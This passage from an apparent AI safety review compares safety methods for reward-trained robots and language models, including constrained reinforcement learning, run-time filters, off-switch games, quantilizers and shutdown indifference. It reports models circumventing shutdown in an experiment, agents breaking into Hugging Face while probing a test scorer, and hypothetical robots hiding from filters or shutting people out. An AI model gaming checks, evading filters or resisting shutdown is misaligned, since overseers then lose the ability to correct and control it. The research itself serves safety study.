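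Behavioural tests are the easiest safety methods to reuse, because they only require the system to act. Adapting the gridworlds from reinforcement-learning agents to language models took little more than a change of format, and there is no obvious reason why tests couldn't be adapted in the other direction. HazardArena's pairs of safe and dangerous tasks would work on any robot, regardless of how it learned. But the results may mean something different for a different kind of agent. For example, a personality questionnaire that detects flattery in chatbots might reveal nothing about a planner.

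Experimental designs transfer as well. Researchers can deliberately train a bad goal into a model and see whether another team finds it, or train a model in an environment where it can cheat and see whether the cheating spreads to other tasks. Both experiments would also work with a planner, and the results could differ from those for language models.

Language models could also help monitor the agents that come after them, as in the earlier proposal for a judge that reviews a robot's recordings. They will probably help build these agents too, so it matters whether they do that work honestly.

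Another reply is that a planner could use a large world model trained on video and text of human life. If that model represents a child in pain, as a model that predicts events in kitchens well probably would, designers could attach the reward to this representation instead of training a classifier on a few thousand labels. Marklund and colleagues' assumption that nothing generalises would be much too pessimistic for such an agent.

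Byrnes would presumably accept that the agent has this knowledge but answer that it could still fail to care, as a callous person can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. Attaching a reward to the world model's concept would give the agent a reason to care, but a strong planner could then find and exploit the errors in that learned concept. Still, a concept learned from an enormous record of human life should have far fewer errors than a small classifier, and it may be good enough for an agent that searches only a little.

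Another commenter expects developers to add reinforcement learning, long-term memory and continued learning to language models one at a time. Safety researchers could then study systems with most of the dangerous features before anyone combined them all. The commenter still finds the last step "pretty scary", because the complete system would be new.

### Language models trained to succeed

Byrnes's contrast was clearer before developers began to train language models heavily on checkable tasks. He acknowledges this and describes a language model's behaviour as a mixture, in which some is nice and stays nice, some is nice only until a better opportunity comes along, and the rest is incoherent or unpleasant.

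Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behavior is sincerely nice, 3% is nice only in appearance, and 37% is unpleasant. Training on human preferences removes the unpleasant part, which leaves about 95% and 5%. It can't change the 20 to 1 ratio between the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same to the people giving feedback. Byrnes thinks that training on success raises the insincere share, because it also strengthens lying and cheating if the checks allow them. His evidence at the time was a general argument and reports from heavy users that newer models cheated more.

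The gridworld experiments provide some better evidence, because the gap between the visible reward and the hidden score appeared only after reinforcement learning. The experiments used small models in toy games, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

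This evidence supports the part of Byrnes's argument about specification gaming fairly well, and it suggests that pretraining on human text does not prevent such gaming. It supports his claim about scheming much more weakly, because an agent can exploit a scorer without planning to turn on people, and a model that does so may still have most of the decency it learned from text.

Byrnes treats the distinction as a matter of degree. He says his 99% estimate may stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. He also rejects building powerful AI only from language models as a way to avoid the danger. He doubts language models can get that far, and expects any that did would have relied much more on reinforcement learning and continued learning, and much less on human text.

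## Limits on actions enforced in training and at run time

Developers can limit what an agent does even when they can't be sure its goals are good. They can train a kitchen robot to clear the table quickly while keeping the kettle away from a child, or put a separate program between the robot's policy and its motors to slow the arm when it gets too close to the child. Neither approach relies on human text, so both can work on an agent trained only on reward, which may not otherwise be careful.

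### A limit on average cost

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually write such limits into training with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next situation, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a second score that counts harm or rule-breaking. Training then looks for the policy π that

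maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the average total reward per run, J_C is the average total cost per run, and d is the limit. In one of the tests in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the cost is 1 for every step in which a simulated robot moves faster than a set speed, and d is 25.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but would have to guess its size. In the earlier kettle example, the right size depended on how often accidents happened. The constrained version finds the penalty automatically. It trains the policy to maximise

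J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and after each round of training it changes the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

In the kettle example, the reckless route saved 3 steps and scalded the child 10% of the time. Suppose the developers allow scalds in 2% of runs, which is far too many but keeps the arithmetic simple. When λ is below 30, the reckless route scores higher because its average penalty of 0.1 × λ is less than the 3 steps it saves, and each round raises λ by 0.08η. When λ is above 30, the careful route scores higher, and each round lowers λ by 0.02η. The multiplier therefore settles around 30, the right penalty, without anyone having to calculate it.

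The policy itself doesn't settle. It switches between always reckless and always careful, and is reckless in about one round out of five. *CSPO* (2026) describes similar overshooting and oscillation in standard multiplier methods. The limit still holds on average over the whole of training, because adding up the updates gives

average cost over K rounds − d ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK).

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this bound. If η is 1 and λ has risen from 0 to 30 after 10,000 rounds, the average scald rate over those rounds is at most 2.3%. But a family gets only the robot's final policy, which might be reckless every time, so developers need to measure that policy's scald rate separately.

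Even a perfect solution would be troubling, because the fastest policy that meets the limit takes the reckless route 20% of the time, chosen at random. A limit on an average permits some reckless behaviour, and a good optimiser will use all that is permitted.

The robot also has to break the limit to learn. With η at 1, it would take the reckless route for the first 375 rounds, until λ reached 30. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes avoiding all violations during learning as nearly impossible for an agent without a model of its surroundings. A robot that handles boiling water therefore has to do this training in simulation.

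### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS) applied this method to vision-language-action models. The experiments used a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. A mobile robot had to find an object in one of several rooms, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or find one and then pick it up.

The scenes contained five kinds of hazard: narrow corners, obstacles that the robot had seen but could no longer see, fragile things close together, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Some violations added 1 to the cost at every step they lasted, and others added 1 when they ended. The researchers limited the cost to 20% of what FLaRe, an existing method that trains only for task success, had reached.

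| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose by about three percentage points on average. Another table in the paper gives the last cost as 9.0. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations did worse on both measures in the third task, with 45% success and a cost of 18.2. On the first task, Zhang and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched the multiplier's success rate.

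When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the chosen hazards, its cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The method therefore shares a weakness with imitation learning, since the robot learns to avoid mainly the dangers that somebody put into the training scenes. The robot coped fairly well with changes in lighting, but recolouring the scenes raised its cost on the third task from 9.0 to 15.3.

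The most encouraging result came from tasks that the robot could not complete. Given unfamiliar goals and instructions, the FLaRe robot kept colliding with things and had an average safety cost of 71.7. SafeVLA tended to explore for a while and then stop, and its average was 2.2. A kitchen robot that doesn't understand its instructions should also stop, but only after putting down anything hazardous it is holding, such as a hot kettle.

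SafeVLA's success rates look less reassuring in later work. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained SafeVLA themselves and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. It succeeded in 59% of the navigation runs and 34% of the runs that also required picking something up. Their average costs were almost the same as in the original study, so the stricter counting probably explains most of the difference in success rates. This suggests that nearly half of SafeVLA's successes on the hardest task included at least one violation.

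### Safe on average, dangerous in one run

In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a policy with an average cost limit of 25 can reach a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and still comply, as long as the other nine runs average no more than about 16. The average over many evenings is therefore the wrong thing to limit when a child is in the kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA removed all runs with a cost above 10. This is hard to reconcile with its average cost of at least 8 on the third task. If no run had a cost above 10, an average that high would mean that at most a fifth of runs were free of violations, but Tayal and Nambi found that at least a third were. The claim may describe only one of the easier tasks.

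Researchers have tried to make the limit hold in every run. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to what the agent observes:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t,

where z is the allowance left and c is the cost of the current step. If the robot may spend one second per run with the kettle near the child and has already spent 0.8, it can see that only 0.2 remains and choose a different route. If training covers many starting allowances, one policy can serve them all, rather like the cost-conditioned policies described earlier. Limits that must hold at every step with certainty are harder. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites work by McMahan and Zhu that gives algorithms for them along with proofs of how hard the problem is.

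Tayal and Nambi replace the sum of costs with the worst moment. They define a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when a situation is safe and negative when it breaks the limit, and train a network to estimate

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(s_t).

(The full formula also discounts later moments.) For the kettle, ℓ could be its distance from the child minus half a metre. If the best available policy still brings the kettle as close as 0.4 metres, V is −0.1, however well the rest of the run goes. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid a violation, which may be true well before the violation happens.

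Their training then treats safe and unsafe situations separately. The policy learns only from the task reward where the estimate is comfortably positive, and only to raise the estimate elsewhere. In one simulated navigation task, this gave 54% success without violations, compared with 33% when the estimate served as a penalty everywhere. Over five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's success rate averaged 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. ShieldVLA's rate was still only 32% to 68%, so the worst-case formula doesn't give a worst-case guarantee when a network has to estimate its value.

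ShieldVLA also avoids the delay of the slow judge discussed earlier. A vision-language model scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it, but only during training, so the trained robot does not have to wait for the scores.

### Shields and rules that a computer can run

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing multiplier methods with a hard safety filter and says that physical systems often need safeguards during operation as well. A run-time safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a limit.

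One kind of filter, called a shield, is built from formal rules. Engineers write a rule in logic, such as "the kettle is never in a square next to the child", and a simplified model of how the child and the robot carrying the kettle can move between squares on the kitchen floor. A computer works backwards from the forbidden situations to find every position from which the child could force one. The shield blocks moves into those positions as well as the forbidden ones. For example, it would keep the robot out of a corner, because the child could walk up to it there and leave it no legal move.

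If the simplified model is right, the rule holds in every run. But the model quickly becomes large. With 100 squares, there are 10,000 combinations of positions for the kettle and one child, and a million with a second child. People also have to think of the rules.

*RoboSafe* (2025) has a vision-language model write the rules as the robot works, and does two kinds of check before each step. Its tests used household planners built on GPT-4o, which choose steps such as "turn on the microwave".

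- It looks at the scene, retrieves similar past cases and writes a short test in code, for example whether the robot is holding a knife. If the test finds a danger, RoboSafe blocks the step.
- It works out from the instruction which steps must follow or precede others, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to violate this, RoboSafe inserts the missing step.

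Turning the judgement into code lets an engineer read why the robot stopped. The tests covered three planners on the SafeAgentBench household tasks, and the figures below are averages.

| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Rules written by hand (AgentSpec) | 66% | 91% |
| A model judging each action (ThinkSafe) | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

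ThinkSafe blocked nearly as many dangerous tasks, but it also stopped three quarters of the harmless ones. The hand-written rules caused few problems but prevented little harm. RoboSafe's 5% rate also stayed about the same when prompts used role-play to trick the planner, probably because it checks the scene and the robot's recent steps.

RoboSafe was much weaker on dangers that develop over time, such as a kettle that is safe now but will be within a child's reach in a minute. Planners without a safeguard produced a safe plan for 10% of these tasks, and RoboSafe raised that to 37%. Its starting examples came from a separate part of the same benchmark as its tests, so its performance in an unfamiliar home could be worse.

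### Slowing down near the edge

Household planners choose from a list of named steps, but a robot arm chooses a speed and a direction many times a second. For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the limit. The filter takes the policy's proposed action u_p and chooses the action u that

minimises ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

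The left-hand part keeps the robot's action as close as possible to the policy's output. On the right, dh/dt is how fast the safety margin is changing, and α is a positive number the engineer sets. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

Suppose the kettle must stay at least 0.5 metres from the child, and α is 1 per second. Then h is their distance apart in metres minus 0.5. If the child stands still, the kettle may approach at up to h metres per second.

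- At 1.5 metres, h is 1 and the kettle may approach at 1 metre per second.
- At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 and it may approach at only 0.2 metres per second.
- At 0.5 metres, it may not approach at all.

A robot that always used the full allowance from 1.5 metres would be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.64 after two, and would never reach 0.5. The filter also leaves harmless parts of the movement alone. If, at 0.7 metres, the policy proposes moving towards the child at 0.8 metres per second and sideways at 0.6, the filter cuts the approach to 0.2 and keeps the sideways speed. This avoids stopping the robot mid-swing, which was a serious problem with blocking actions outright.

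α determines how late the robot can brake. With α at 10 per second, the kettle could approach at 1 metre per second until it was 0.6 metres from the child, and would then have to slow at about 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of a falling object. With α at 1 per second, braking from the same speed requires a tenth of that deceleration. If the filter is designed for harder braking than the arm can achieve, it will let the kettle get too close.

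The rule is harder to satisfy when the child is moving. If she runs towards the kettle at 1 metre per second when it is 0.7 metres away, the rule requires the robot to retreat at 0.8 metres per second. If there is a wall behind the arm, no action satisfies the rule. A second limit on acceleration, to keep the water from spilling, can also rule out such a sudden retreat. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit the robot should break when it cannot meet both.

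### A barrier on a vision-language-action model

The calculation requires the child's position, but a vision-language-action model receives only images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a system called AEGIS to supply the missing position information.

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
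2. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras turn that region into a cloud of points in space.
3. A program removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the rest. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand.
4. The filter uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as h and corrects the robot's movements.

The language model picks out the relevant object, which it does well, and geometric calculations handle the movement. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem at that stage.

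Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 simulated tasks and ran 1,600 trials, with π0.5 as the underlying robot model. When the arm could both move and rotate its hand, the share of trials without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because a robot that knocks things over often hides or moves the object it needs. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

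In those results, collisions still occurred in 31% of runs. A theorem guarantees no collisions, but it assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle, cleaned the point cloud accurately, and completely enclosed the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. They also note that the filter protects only the hand, so another part of the arm can hit something.

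These gaps seem more serious in a kitchen. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which would include a child's outstretched hand. The ellipsoid around the robot's hand has a fixed size, so a kettle the robot was holding would probably stick out of it. AEGIS also tracks only one obstacle, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

The filter can push the robot into situations that its training hardly covered. Hu and colleagues observed that the robot may avoid an obstacle and then fail its task. In their example, if the filter raises an arm to a height that was rare in the training data, the policy may behave erratically and fail to get back to its goal. Training the policy with the filter on might help, since the robot would then practise recovering from the filter's corrections.

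### Tests on real robots

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with a real Franka arm on two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. They report that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but they show this on video and give no success rates. The evidence for the other methods is similar. Zhang and colleagues deployed SafeVLA on a two-armed robot for one picking-up task, also shown on video. RoboSafe stopped a small arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below.

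By September 2026, Tayal and Nambi still listed physical robots as the next step for ShieldVLA. These demonstrations show that the software runs on real hardware, but they are much too small to estimate an accident rate. If the true rate were one in a hundred runs, a team would still see no accidents in 20 trials about 82% of the time.

Better sensors might help as much as better filters. Safe-Night VLA, a 2026 system from Li and colleagues, gives a robot model thermal and depth images and adds a control barrier filter at run time. A thermal camera could distinguish a hot kettle from an empty one, which an ordinary camera may not be able to do.

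### Planners with the limit built in

In LeCun's proposal, which AMI Labs is pursuing, the limits would be part of how the agent chooses. The planner would use a world model f to predict the situations s that follow from a sequence of actions a, and choose the sequence that minimises

task cost(s₁, …, s_T) + guardrail cost(s₁, …, s_T), with s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

Designers would write the guardrail costs and fix them so that later training could not remove them. A chatbot's refusals are learned behaviors that a user can get around with prompts.

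A guardrail can be either a penalty added to the total that the planner minimises or a strict limit. If it is only a penalty, the planner will accept a violation that saves enough steps, and designers again have to guess how large the penalty should be. AMI's phrase "subject to" suggests a strict limit, under which the planner would reject every plan that it predicts will bring the kettle within half a metre of the child.

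Roboticists already do something similar with hand-written models, in a method called model predictive control. According to Poria and colleagues, this method gives safety guarantees in structured settings, but it needs an accurate model, gets slow as the number of joints and contacts grows, and often needs tuning for each robot. A learned world model would greatly reduce the manual work, but would probably lose some of the accuracy that the guarantees depend on.

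A planner that searches widely will find plans that the world model misjudges, just as it would find plans that a classifier misjudges. Suppose the model's predictions of the kettle's distance from the child have errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and every fast plan would actually move the kettle past the child at a distance of 0.4 metres. The model will wrongly predict a distance of at least 0.5 metres for about 2.3% of these plans, so a planner that considers 100 of them will probably find one that looks safe and choose it.

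A safety margin helps a lot if the errors are this predictable. If the planner requires a predicted distance of 0.7 metres, a plan that actually passes at 0.4 metres is accepted only about once in a billion times. But a learned model's errors can be much larger in situations unlike its training data, such as a child crouching under the table, and a kitchen is too small for a margin that would cover an error of two metres.

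Training against a world model has the same weakness. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model under a cost limit, using a video world model to predict the safety costs of its actions. This would let a robot practise near a child without a child present, which would solve much of the problem of learning from accidents. But the policy would also learn from the video model's errors. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the multiplier worked as intended where the learned cost predictions were accurate.

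### Limits that nobody can write down

All these methods need an accurate description of the situation and a limit that somebody can write as a formula or a rule. They suit collisions well, because distance and speed are measurable and nearly everyone agrees on what counts as too close. The limit applies equally to a policy that learned by copying people and to one that learned from reward, so for this kind of harm these methods are a better starting point than safety methods built for chatbots.

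Limits on actions are poorly suited to preventing misuse. In the study of forces by Xie and colleagues, the same push could massage a neck or strangle someone. A cap on force low enough to prevent strangling might also prevent the massage, and a higher cap would allow both. Whether the movement is harmful depends on what the person wants and how their body responds, and the robot may not be able to measure either reliably.

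Deception is even harder to limit this way because it depends on what another person believes, and there is no agreed formula for how far a true but misleading answer is from a lie. Developers of software agents can still use simple rules to block actions such as emails to outside addresses or trades without an approval ticket, whatever the agent's reasons. Blocking outside emails will stop an agent from sending a deceptive email to a stranger, but not from misleading the people it works with.

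RoboSafe extends the range of dangers that rules can cover by using a vision-language model to turn a vague danger into a rule that code can check. The rule depends on how accurately the model interprets the scene, so it is less reliable than an ordinary formal rule.

A limit also doesn't change the agent's goal. Suppose the kitchen robot keeps learning from a reward for speed with the barrier filter switched on. The filter slows the kettle near the child only while the cameras can see her. Runs where something blocks the view will be faster and earn more reward, so training could teach the robot to carry the kettle behind the open fridge door, even if it has no concept of hiding. Developers could make the robot stop whenever it loses sight of the child, but it might then learn to shut her out of the kitchen, which breaks neither rule.

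## Agents built to defer, to do less or to accept shutdown

A kitchen robot that learns to carry the kettle behind the fridge door obeys its filter, but its goal still gives it an incentive to get round the filter. Other proposals change the goal. Some make the agent unsure what people want, so that it gains by letting them overrule it. Others penalise it for changing its surroundings too much, stop it from searching for the very best plan, remove any preference about when it stops running, or base its reward on a person's approval of each step. Almost none of these methods needs language, so they could suit an agent like MuZero, but most tests have used small games.

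### A robot with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its own off switch working. In their game, the robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, which is worth U to the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0;
- switch itself off, for 0.

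The robot tries to maximise U, the value of the outcome to the person, but it has only probabilities for what U might be.

Suppose the kitchen robot finds a pile of children's drawings on the table and could throw them away. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the parents would be glad, worth +10, and 0.4 that they would be upset, worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot waits for a parent who never makes mistakes, the parent will stop it in the bad case, so waiting is worth

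0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The off switch is therefore worth 4 points to the robot. If the parent makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4.

The same calculation applies to any probability p above one half that the action is good. The robot waits only if the person's error rate e is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is wrong in fewer than one in a hundred decisions.

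In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = average of π(U) × U − max(average of U, 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The left-hand term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The other term is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch. Δ can fall below zero only if the person is not perfectly rational, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it sometimes should. For example, they argue that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

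The weakness is that σ shrinks as the robot collects evidence about what the parents want, which gives it less reason to wait. A robot that was 99.9% sure, but wrong, would ignore almost any parent. Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions available.

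They also point out that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The robot also has to care about U. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is fairly unconcerned about this. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because the order changes what the dog prefers. He argues that an agent with some regard for human preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. This is plausible for a language model that has absorbed a great deal of human decency, but much less so for Byrnes's imagined planner, which learned only that a clear table earns reward. The off-switch game shows why the right kind of goal would produce deference,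 but it is a one-move theoretical model and gives no method for training that goal into an agent.

Researchers have since tried to make agents obey shutdown more reliably. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act, and the person sends the robot their wishes about shutdown along with their other preferences. A non-Archimedean utility is one in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. An agent that ranked obedience to shutdown this way would not disobey in order to clear any number of tables, however sure it was that the parents were mistaken.

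### A Minecraft assistant that guesses the goal

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Both players try to maximise the average return. Each reward depends on the situation, both players' actions, and θ, a description of the person's goal. The assistant never sees θ and has to infer it from the person's behaviour. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because the reward depends on the person's true goal and not on the person's opinion.

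Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version in Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing. Nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong, so building little was the safest policy. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it build slightly more. But the researchers warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant would get more of it by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. A robot that shut parents out of the kitchen to finish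 sooner would be failing in the same way.

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. One network produces a policy, a value estimate, a guess at which block belongs in each position, and a prediction of what the person will do next. A tree search then uses these outputs to plan. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person and compared it with two assistants that had learned by imitation, much as language models do.

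| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions left to the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person's next actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also copies an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

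This is good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can produce useful behaviour on a fairly large problem without any language. It's weaker evidence about safety, because nobody tried to switch the assistant off and the worst it could do was misplace a block.

The way the person was simulated mattered a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games and tried eight ways of modelling them. Simulated players that only maximised reward built 79% to 82% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. An assistant trained with a poor model would draw the wrong conclusions from what real people did. The best model combined imitation with planning.

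Training also requires the true goal, because the network learns by comparing its guess with the hidden blueprint. A home has no blueprint, so a robot could adapt to a family within what it had already learned but could not easily continue this training there. The list of possible goals must also contain the right one. If every θ in training is an arrangement of plates, the robot will quickly learn where the parents like their plates but will not learn whether they mind it carrying a kettle over their child.

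Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games for chatbots too. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They have not tested this.

### Penalties for changing too much

Designers can easily reward a robot for a clear table, but they can't list everything it might damage on the way. Attainable utility preservation replaces the list with a general penalty for changing what the agent could achieve. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

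R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|,

where R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Q is the return the agent could then get on some unrelated goal, and "nothing" means doing nothing for that step.

Suppose the unrelated goal is to fill a blue cup, and the robot can currently expect a return of 0.8 on it. Sweeping all the crockery onto the floor would clear the table three steps sooner but cut that return to 0.1. With λ at 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 points, which outweighs the three steps saved. The robot therefore avoids the sweep without having been told that crockery matters.

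The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. When a parent is about to switch the robot off, Q falls to near 0 if the robot does nothing and stays at 0.8 if it blocks the switch. The robot loses 4 points for this difference, so the formula also discourages it from resisting shutdown. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), begins with this method.

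The main test used SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, so a careless move can destroy things the agent never touched. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, listed this kind of penalty as needing further research before it could work in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it on four SafeLife tasks. Basing the penalty on a single randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects and still finish its task, with a modest loss in performance. This is surprising because a random goal has no obvious connection to what people want to preserve.

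The method needs no language or examples of harm, but its penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities. Scalding a child would hardly change the robot's chances of filling the blue cup later, so the penalty would be small however bad the injury. Those chances would change more if the robot predicted that the parents would switch it off afterwards, so the penalty would mainly deter scalds that the parents notice.

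Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a robot holding a full kettle. Q is a learned estimate, so if the robot discovered a new way to gain control of the kitchen, the penalty would not account for it until Q was updated to reflect it.

### Taking a good plan instead of the best one

A planner that searches hard enough will find the mistakes in its reward. A quantilizer avoids the hardest searching by choosing at random among plans that are merely good. It starts from a trusted distribution β, such as the movements of human operators, and ranks the plans by expected reward. It then picks from the top fraction q:

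π(x) = β(x) / q if plan x is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

Sampling from the top fraction q of human plans limits harm, because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among humans. If one human movement in 100,000 is dangerous and the robot samples from the top 1%, the chance that its movement is dangerous is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the reward function wrongly favours dangerous movements. A planner that maximised the same reward could choose a dangerous movement every time.

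*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses apples to explain the appeal of agents that search less hard for the best option. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely to be fine, but an agent that searches hard for the apple with the highest score may end up with the rotten one.

A quantilizer can still be dangerous within this limit. In the earlier example, half the recorded kettle runs were reckless and fast, and 5% of all runs ended in a scald. A quantilizer with q = ½ that chose from the faster half would be reckless every time and would scald the child in 10% of runs, which is twice the recorded rate and the most the limit allows.

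The formula for a quantilizer closely resembles the one for conditional training, with "in the top fraction" replacing "good". Physical Intelligence has already used something close to a quantilizer on large robot models, though to improve competence, not safety. Its "Advantage: positive" label usually marked the best 40% of a robot's own attempts.

Quantilizers face three serious objections. First, *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human operators can supply one for a robot, but MuZero learns only from its own play, and choosing from the best 1% of random chess moves would still produce bad chess. Second, a designer has to choose how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) develops quantilising agents for reinforcement learning, but takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent could adapt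 it. Third, quantilizers are cautious in every decision, including those where hard optimisation would be harmless. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects them to perform significantly worse for this reason and does not consider the safety benefit worth the loss.

Continued learning would weaken the guarantee further. If developers retrain the robot on its own selected runs and use the result as the new β, the possible increases in harm multiply from round to round. With q at 40%, each round could make a dangerous movement 2.5 times as common, and five rounds could make it nearly 100 times as common. The limit on harm holds only while β stays fixed, so it does not cover most agents that keep learning.

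### Indifference to when the run ends

All of this may fail and leave people with a badly behaved agent they want to turn off. An agent trained on reward has a reason to prevent that, since it gets no reward after shutdown. Evidence that language models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and then learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions.

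Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting four coins to collecting two if both runs last ten steps, but has no preference between a run of ten steps and one of twenty, and chooses between them at random. Thornley proves that this, together with other conditions, makes an agent neutral under uncertainty, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to change when shutdown is likely to happen. It acts roughly as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down.

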